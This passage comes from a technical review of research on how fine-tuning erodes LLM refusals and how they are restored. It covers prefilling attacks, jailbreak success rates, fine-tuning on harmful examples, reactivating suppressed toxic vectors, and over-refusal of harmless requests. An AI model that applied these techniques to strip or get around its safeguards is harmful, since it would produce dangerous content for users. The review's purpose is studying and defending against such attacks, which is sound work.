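| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama, Alpaca with LoRA | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, Alpaca with LoRA | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Under full fine-tuning, the copies with 256 extra examples always ended up complying more than the ordinary chat model, as elasticity predicts. But increasing the number of extra examples from 256 to 10,000 always reduced final compliance, which is the opposite of what elasticity predicts. The LoRA runs showed no consistent pattern.

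The comparison is limited because Ji and colleagues made their prediction about training on unsafe answers, while Guo and colleagues used ordinary ones. Models with zero measured compliance can also differ greatly in how firmly they refuse, and a single measurement after 25 updates can't show which model's refusals disappeared fastest. Still, elasticity isn't enough reason for a developer to conclude that more refusal training makes a model easier to break.

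The drop in MMLU scores is harder to explain as a return to pretraining. MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so a model that was only returning to its pretrained state should have kept that knowledge. Llama's score instead fell almost to chance after 5,000 examples.

Fine-tuning also seems to have made the models more compliant than they were after pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that pretrained models refused 48 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for chat models. If fine-tuning only returned a model to its pretrained state, the model should still refuse about half of such requests, but one of Guo and colleagues' models complied with 85.7 percent. The tests and models differ, but the extra compliance probably came from the Alpaca examples, which consist of requests and helpful answers.

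Bach and colleagues looked for the drift more directly by comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. After training on random Dolly examples, Qwen was closer to its pretrained version (0.15) than to its safety-trained one (0.23), but Llama was much closer to its safety-trained version (0.11) than to its pretrained one (0.55). In both models, examples with large gradients moved the predictions further towards those of the pretrained version than examples with medium-sized gradients did. Since many of the large-gradient examples have short answers, the drift may partly reflect answer style rather than a pull from the pretraining data.

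### Recovery from fifty examples, ten or one

Refusals can return even faster than they were lost. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful compliance back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Recovery took about 10 and 35 updates, respectively, with the settings they report (five passes in batches of eight).

Refusal came back faster than it was lost, but this is weak evidence about whether the model had retained it. Ordinary examples weaken refusal as a side effect, whereas safety examples train it directly. Any behaviour would probably return faster under direct training than it faded under unrelated training.

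The repair brought back refusals but not general knowledge. Llama's MMLU score rose only from 30.6 to 32.7 for the copy with 256 extra refusals and from 27.6 to 28.1 for the copy with 10,000, so the safety examples hadn't reversed the fine-tuning as a whole. For the fully fine-tuned copies with 10,000 extra refusals, the repair also lowered scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 points for Qwen.

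Ung and colleagues reported a similarly quick recovery. After their models had forgotten a safety task, training on 5 percent of its original data nearly restored their accuracy. For two of the tasks, that is about 110 examples, but the models trained for 100 steps and must have repeated each example many times. With all the original data available, five steps gave nearly the same result. Ung and colleagues don't report how accurate a model was after its first five steps on the task, which is needed to calculate savings.

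Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of safety examples to one, a question about bypassing a system's security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. They trained on it for ten epochs, or ten updates. The table gives harmful compliance on HEx-PHI before and after the repair.

| Earlier fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
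| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| School maths | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |

(Llama starts lower here than in Guo and colleagues' study, probably because the two studies used different automatic graders.) The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

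Zhang and colleagues repaired the model with one example, but they chose it from 256 candidates. They searched for the example that would best bring the model's responses to harmful requests back towards those of the original safety-trained model, while changing its other answers as little as possible. A developer who has the original model can do the same, but the repair then uses information from that model as well as from the one example.

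The search wasn't essential, though. Other single examples also reduced a Llama 2 model's harmful compliance, which started at 95.2 percent. The least effective, a refusal to write malware, reduced it to 16.4 percent. A refusal to disclose someone's personal data reduced it to 1.2 percent, and each of three general refusals reduced it to between 0 and 0.3 percent.

### Why one example can be enough

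Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. They found that the gradient from one refusal, taken as a matrix for each part of the network, is concentrated mostly in a few directions. For the three general refusals, these directions overlapped by 75 to 94 percent with those from the whole set of 256. Different refusals therefore change the weights in nearly the same way, so training repeatedly on one can replace training on many.

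This makes the quick recovery easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the model retained any of its refusal training. Different refusals might also produce similar gradients in a model that was never trained to refuse. Besides training towards refusal, such a model would need a way to tell which requests are harmful, and probes can already find that distinction after pretraining.

Recovery was equally quick after very different amounts of damage. Llama 2 models fine-tuned on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples all recovered within ten epochs, and so did models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If the harmful training had been gradually erasing something the model needs for refusal, one might expect the most heavily damaged models to recover more slowly. The training may not have erased anything the model needs for refusal. Alternatively, ten updates may be enough to teach refusal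 to almost any chat model, and then the test can't detect how much was lost.

### What a forced apology shows

Guo and colleagues also brought back some refusals without training, by making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After Llama was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, the forced opening reduced harmful compliance from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the copy with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the copy with 10,000. They argue that a fixed phrase contains no safety knowledge, so the model must have kept what it needs to refuse.

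But the phrase supplies the decision to refuse, and even a model without safety training would probably continue an apology as a refusal. It would probably also make the model refuse some harmless requests, because it doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To interpret the result, researchers would need to test the phrase on harmless requests and on a pretrained model.

The difference between the two copies is more informative, since both received the same phrase. The copy with more refusal training was much more likely to continue refusing, so some effect of that training had probably survived. That effect may have been only a tendency to follow an apology with the rest of a standard refusal.

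### Remembered or taught again?

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran their repair on a matched chat model without refusal training. Savings can't be calculated without that comparison, so none of these recoveries yet counts as evidence of memory.

Other studies give only a rough idea of how many examples such a model would need. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that mixing a few hundred safety examples into ordinary instruction data made a pretrained model substantially safer. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also reports that a small number of safety examples in the fine-tuning data can greatly improve safety without making a model less useful. A few hundred examples were enough in Bianchi and colleagues' mixture, but fewer might have been enough too. The mixture also contained thousands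 of examples that rewarded compliance, so comparing that number with Zhang and colleagues' single example would greatly exaggerate savings.

Pretrained models may need very few examples to learn refusal, since many already refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that they refused 48 percent of harmful requests. They refused only 3 percent of harmless ones, the same as chat models, so they weren't reluctant to answer in general. In two of the models, chat training seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism for refusal. LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this pattern. Its training data predates ChatGPT's release, so it could not have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers.

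A description of the assistant can be enough to make a pretrained model refuse harmful requests. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, its author reports that Pythia 12B, an older pretrained model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the request and labels for the two speakers. When the prompt also described a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them without any safety examples, though often incompetently. But a model that refuses everything would also score 100 percent, so the result would be more informative alongside the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt.

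Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that their example taught the models something new. In all 39 comparisons in their main table, the repaired model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original had before any damage. Mistral's compliance rate, for instance, started at 23.6 percent, rose to 98.5 after the damage and fell to 16.4 after the repair. Remembering its original training could account for at most 74.9 points of that 82.1-point fall, because it would only bring the rate back to 23.6 percent. The remaining 7.2 points must come from new learning, and some of the 74.9 may as well.

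The wording of one published refusal also suggests that the repaired model copied its new training example instead of returning to its old way of refusing, though one answer can't establish a pattern. The original Llama model refused a request about explosives by explaining that they are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model refused in two short sentences and told the user to follow safety guidelines, much like the single refusal in its training.

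Zhang and colleagues could check this with little compute by training the undamaged Mistral model on the same example. If its harmful compliance also fell to about 16 percent, the example would seem to determine the final rate, whether or not the model had been damaged first.

The repair resembles retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. A single example about computer security restored refusals of requests about violence, fraud and many other topics. That example couldn't have taught the model which of those requests are harmful, so the knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. But the knowledge may have come from pretraining rather than refusal training.

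### Whether the repaired models refuse too much

A repair is useful only if the model still answers harmless requests, and Zhang and colleagues' repaired models did. They were almost as good as before the repair at writing database queries, solving maths problems and summarising dialogues. A repaired Llama 2 model scored 45.76 on MMLU, compared with 45.78 before.

These tasks would not reveal whether a repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. A model could answer maths problems perfectly and still refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Neither study tested its repaired models on such requests.

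Zhang and colleagues did find excessive refusals in a second version of their repair, which added the main directions of the safety gradient to the model's weights in one edit instead of training it step by step. The safe range for the strength of this edit was fairly narrow. Harmful compliance fell to nearly zero above 0.8 on their scale, but above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests and its performance on ordinary tasks dropped quickly.

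### Unsafe behaviour also returns quickly

A repaired model may still retain what it learned from unsafe data. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, studied this with bias and toxicity, not refusal. They trained LLaMA 7B on safe examples, then on a mixture of unsafe examples and ordinary tasks. The model's bias score rose from 0 to 0.57. Further training on safe examples lowered it to 0.01, but the model also forgot some of what it had learned from the ordinary tasks.

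They then alternated between the two kinds of training in sessions of 2,000 steps. Whenever the model saw the unsafe examples again, its bias returned at once, and it became more biased over the long run. The repeated safety training had suppressed the unsafe behaviour without erasing it. The bias may have returned so quickly partly because the model had memorised the examples, which were the same each time, but the bias appeared on test questions the model had not trained on.

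If refusal behaves similarly, a company that repairs a customised model should not assume that the model has returned to its original state. It may refuse as often as the original but lose its refusals sooner the next time someone fine-tunes it. In Zhao, Deng and colleagues' experiment, removing unsafe examples before training worked better than repair and kept the bias low in every later session.

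## Whether refusal training removes the ability to answer harmful requests

Refusal training seems to leave most of the ability to answer harmful requests intact, since models quickly stop refusing after benign fine-tuning. More direct evidence comes from studies that looked for the suppressed behaviour inside networks, and from models that were never trained on the harmful material.

### Toxic text in a small model

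Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference tuning stops a model from writing toxic text. They used GPT-2 Medium, an early language model with 24 layers. The feed-forward part (MLP) of each layer adds up 4,096 stored vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \phi(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, and the function $\phi$ stays close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Each vector $v_i$ makes certain words more probable, but only when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as its key, $k_i$.

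To find the vectors behind toxic text, researchers trained a linear probe on toxic comments and picked the 128 vectors closest to the probe in direction. Many of these promoted insults and swear words. When the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting just one of the vectors from the last layer's hidden state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, the loss is

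$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text. After about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, the toxicity score had dropped to 0.208.

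The toxic vectors had hardly changed, and neither had the rest of the network. The cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout. But many tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to a shift that moved the hidden state away from the toxic vectors' keys, so the vectors contributed less.

Lee, Bai and colleagues reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic vectors by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before the edit. Scaling seven keys can't add a vocabulary of insults, so the network must have kept it. The close match with the original score is less meaningful, because multiplying by ten also amplifies whatever activity the vectors still had. Making the same edit to the original model would show how much of the rise comes from amplification alone.

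Swearing also takes far less knowledge than answering most harmful requests. The experiment shows that preference tuning can suppress a behaviour while leaving its source intact, but it tested only a simple behaviour in a small model.

### A detour for unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to refusal, using an artificial language of instructions. Each instruction combines a task with material to perform it on, and only the combination determines whether it is safe. An English equivalent is that designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are both acceptable, but designing a bomb is not. They taught a small transformer to follow all the instructions, then trained it to answer the unsafe ones with a single "null" token.

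The paper compares three training methods: supervised training on the desired answers, DPO, and a method it calls unlearning. Unlearning rewards the desired answer and also penalises the model for giving probability to the harmful one.

All three produced a similar change. Let $W$ be an MLP weight matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change from that training. In the last two layers, which were examined most closely, $\Delta W$ had a much larger effect on unsafe inputs than on safe ones. It also added output nearly perpendicular to anything $W$ could produce, so $W^\top \Delta W$ was close to zero. This is the condition Zheng and colleagues described. Safety training had therefore added a signal for unsafe inputs without overwriting what the layer already computed.

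Jain and colleagues tested this by replacing $W$ with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changed the network's behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the network trained on desired answers more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals.

Jailbreaks also provide the best evidence that the ability survived. They succeeded against one DPO-trained network between 31.5 and 97.2 percent of the time, depending on the type of jailbreak. The successful ones produced hidden states much like those of safe inputs, so the weight change from safety training, $\Delta W$, barely affected them. The network must still have been able to carry out the unsafe instructions.

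The researchers found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. They compared each chat model with its pretrained version, so the differences also reflect learning to follow instructions. Probes can also separate harmful from harmless requests before any safety training, so the Llama results are weaker evidence about safety training than the artificial-language results.

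### A change to the first few tokens

A model can become very unlikely to give a harmful answer even if training changes only how the answer begins. Suppose the answer $h$ consists of the tokens $h_1, h_2$ and so on. Its probability after request $x$ is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1).$$

If training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the product will be nearly zero too, even if the second factor hasn't changed. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that developers' safety training works largely this way.

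They took 330 harmful requests and had a compromised version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to each. They then fed the same request and answer to a chat model and its pretrained version, and compared the two models' predictions for every token of the answer. At position $t$, the difference is the KL divergence

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})}{p_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})},$$

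where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens and $h_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$.

Suppose, for example, that only two tokens are possible at each position. At the start of the answer, the chat model gives 95 percent to the token that begins a refusal, and the pretrained model gives it 30 percent. The KL divergence between the models is then 0.96. If they give 60 and 55 percent to the same token later in the answer, the divergence there is only 0.005. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, Qi and colleagues likewise found much larger differences over the first few tokens than later on.

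This suggests an easy attack, known as prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer and the model continues it. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. Prefilling the start of a refusal has the opposite effect, and it cut harmful compliance in the pretrained Llama 2 model from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase.

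Later fine-tuning also seems to weaken refusal mainly by changing the first few tokens of the model's answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful compliance rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six updates. The model's predictions changed most at the start of its answers. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept mainly the first five tokens' probabilities near their original values, compliance reached only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent after full training without the penalty. Fine-tuning the model to summarise dialogues raised harmful compliance to 23.4 percent without the penalty and 3.2 percent with it, and the summaries were almost as good with the penalty.

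### Training a model to stop partway

To make safety training affect later parts of an answer, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. Half the time, they trained the chat model to refuse from the start, and the rest of the time to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep answering such instructions as before.

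| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Ordinary answers became only slightly worse. An automatic judge preferred them to a reference model's answers 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent.

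After this training, the model's predictions for later tokens differed more from the pretrained model's. But the new examples taught the model to stop, which didn't require it to lose the ability to continue. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it comply, although ordinary fine-tuning weakened its refusals less than before. The training suppressed harmful answers more thoroughly, but there was no sign that it had removed the ability to write them.

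A model's hidden states seem to carry clear information that an answer is harmful even past the point where the model would refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the hidden states there. The later in the answer the marker came, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

### Why training stops at the opening

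Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that this pattern comes from the way language models learn. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the chat and pretrained models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They think this happens because the training signal weakens over the course of the answer. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which the researchers say dilutes the gradients for those tokens.

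Testing this explanation requires measuring gradient size at each position during safety training. The paper defines such a measure but reports no results from it. Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but only while fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, but so was the loss, so their size may only reflect how much the model still had to learn there.

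Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that safety training rarely covers the middle of a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start by complying, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it. Their 256 examples support this. Training on them used the same token-by-token loss as ordinary supervised training, yet afterwards the model rarely continued a harmful answer even when the attacker had supplied the first 40 tokens. If gradients at later positions were inherently too weak, so few examples shouldn't have been enough.

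Preference tuning does train on whole harmful answers, but the DPO loss scores each answer by its total log-probability. Making the first token a thousand times less probable lowers that total by 6.9, and so does making each of ten tokens about half as probable, so both changes have the same effect on the loss.

Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. At the start of an answer there were about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in ordinary ones, and later in the answer there were about 35 and 25. Most were punctuation and formatting, not harmful words. The counts are hard to interpret because the pretrained model was Llama 3.1 and the chat model was Llama 3. Also, any two models that differ will each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, since each model's probabilities must add up to 1.

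In a more informative experiment, they lowered the scores of these tokens while a Llama 3.1 chat model wrote its answer, in proportion to how much more the pretrained model favoured them. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. This adjustment amplifies existing differences between the two models, so the chat model must still have leaned towards safety in the later tokens, but too weakly to change the answer.

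Safety training often affects only the first few words of an answer, but preference tuning can also affect later words if developers change the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

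### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Developers who want more than refusal can try to remove harmful knowledge by unlearning, or keep it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the second option by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack certain specialised biological knowledge, which they measured with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for more dangerous material.

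The filter first searched every document for words on a blocklist. The strictest version removed any document with at least two of these words, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens of text, and those trained on filtered data did as well on general tests as the one trained on unfiltered data.

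O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The table compares how much fine-tuning each approach withstood.

| Approach | What it changes | How much fine-tuning it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching refusal | Which answer the model gives | Six updates on harmful examples undid most of it in Llama 2 |
| Unlearning and similar methods | How the model processes the unwanted material | Typically a few dozen to several hundred steps |
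| Filtering pretraining data | What the model learns in the first place | Up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens |

The first row measures willingness to answer and the third measures knowledge, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A model can become willing again without learning any new facts. The second and third rows are a better comparison because both approaches aim to leave the model without the knowledge. If the post-training methods had erased it, their models should have needed about as much training to acquire it as the filtered models did. They needed less than a tenth as much, which is consistent with evidence from relearning tests that unlearning often leaves knowledge behind.

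A filtered model has the same design and nearly the same general knowledge as its unfiltered counterpart, but was trained on little or none of the relevant material. It can therefore serve as the matched learner in a savings calculation, which makes it the closest researchers have to a true erasure baseline.

The filtered model is an imperfect match for a first-time learner. Some relevant documents probably get past the filter, which would make the model learn faster than a first-time learner should. The strictest filter also removes harmless biology that uses the listed words. Without that background, the model might learn the subject more slowly, and any savings calculated from it would be too high.

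O'Brien and colleagues' models also had no chat or refusal training. To find out whether refusal training erases anything, researchers could give the same refusal training to a filtered and an unfiltered model, then teach both the subject that was filtered out. If the unfiltered model learned it much faster, its knowledge of the subject had survived the refusal training. The models are public, so other groups could run this test. But it would work only for specialised knowledge, because no filter could remove everything a model needs for general tasks such as writing a threatening letter.

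### Do training methods differ?

The studies so far mostly examine one kind of safety training at a time. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on the same pretrained models: supervised training on example answers, supervised training with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning that needs no frozen reference model.

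In the table, the number before each slash is harmful compliance on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and the number after it is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
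| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Every model complied with harmful requests least often after ORPO training, but ORPO used different prompts from the other two methods, which may explain part of its advantage. Training with reasoning was better at avoiding needless refusals in Gemma and Qwen.

The methods also changed the networks in different ways. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from training with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head after supervised training and an MLP in one of the last layers after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after both supervised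 training and ORPO. Whether refusal is shallow, in the sense that it depends on a few components, therefore varies with both the method and the model.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method met all three of their goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They tested only three methods and three models of similar size, which isn't enough to show that this trade-off is unavoidable. They also didn't fine-tune the models further, so their results don't show whether any method removed more of the harmful ability than the others.

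### Training refusals to survive fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, designed a training method specifically to make behaviour survive later fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a model's average reward. Their method maximises the lowest average reward that any nearby model would get, where "nearby" means within a fixed KL divergence, $\rho$. If $\pi$ is the model in training, $Q$ a possible fine-tuned version and $r$ the reward, the goal is

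$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[r].$$

Training can't try every possible $Q$, but the researchers show that it doesn't have to. For a suitable constant $\lambda$, it can instead maximise

$$-\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right],$$

which depends only on the current model's own answers. (Both versions also include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.) A small $\lambda$ gives extra weight to the worst answers, and a very large one brings back the ordinary average.

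For example, suppose model A earns a reward of 1 on 90 percent of its answers and 0 on the rest, while model B always earns 0.85. A scores higher under ordinary training because its average reward is 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.2$, A scores 0.45 and B still scores 0.85. Fine-tuning could easily make A's bad answers more common, but B gives no bad answers for fine-tuning to reinforce.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either this new method or GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or school maths problems. The models trained with the new method kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models. After the maths training, the new version of Mistral solved 56.2 percent of the problems and the GRPO version 55.5 percent, so it hadn't kept more refusals simply by learning less.

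A test without refusals shows the size of the effect more clearly. The researchers trained a model on competition maths with each method and then fine-tuned it on code. Both versions scored 73.0 percent on a maths test before the code training. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3 percent and the best version from the new method scored 64.5 percent. Their scores on code were almost identical.

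The main safety tests used gentle training settings. The learning rate for Alpaca was $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of the rate at which Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that a sensible customer would avoid harsher training because it also damages a model's general helpfulness, but this might not deter an attacker.

These results suggest that how easily refusals disappear depends partly on how developers train them. They provide little evidence about whether the model can still answer harmful requests, because the method rewards a model only for its answers. The method could make refusals last longer without removing any of the knowledge needed to answer those requests.

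### Is retained ability a failure?

Developers can reply that refusal training was never meant to delete knowledge. Lee, Bai and colleagues make a similar point about their toxicity experiment. The DPO objective trains the model to produce less toxic text while preserving as much of its pretrained behaviour as possible, and bypassing the toxic vectors achieved both.

Much of this knowledge is also worth keeping. To warn people which cleaning products not to mix, a model has to know what happens when they are mixed. Erasing everything that could contribute to a harmful answer would remove many useful answers too, whereas a model trained to refuse can use the same knowledge to answer some requests and decline others. By this standard, safety training fails if the model complies when it should refuse or refuses when it should help, but not simply because the underlying ability survives.

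How much protection refusal training gives depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block prefilling, check fine-tuning data and monitor answers. Once it releases the weights, anyone can change them, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer can't recall the copies. If a released model rarely complies with harmful requests in tests, that shows only how it behaves before anyone tampers with it. Before claiming that it lacks a dangerous ability, the developer needs to test it with the refusals removed.

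A model still needs to refuse harmful requests even if dangerous information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had access to a search engine. Training the models to scramble their processing of harmful text helped, but none of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.
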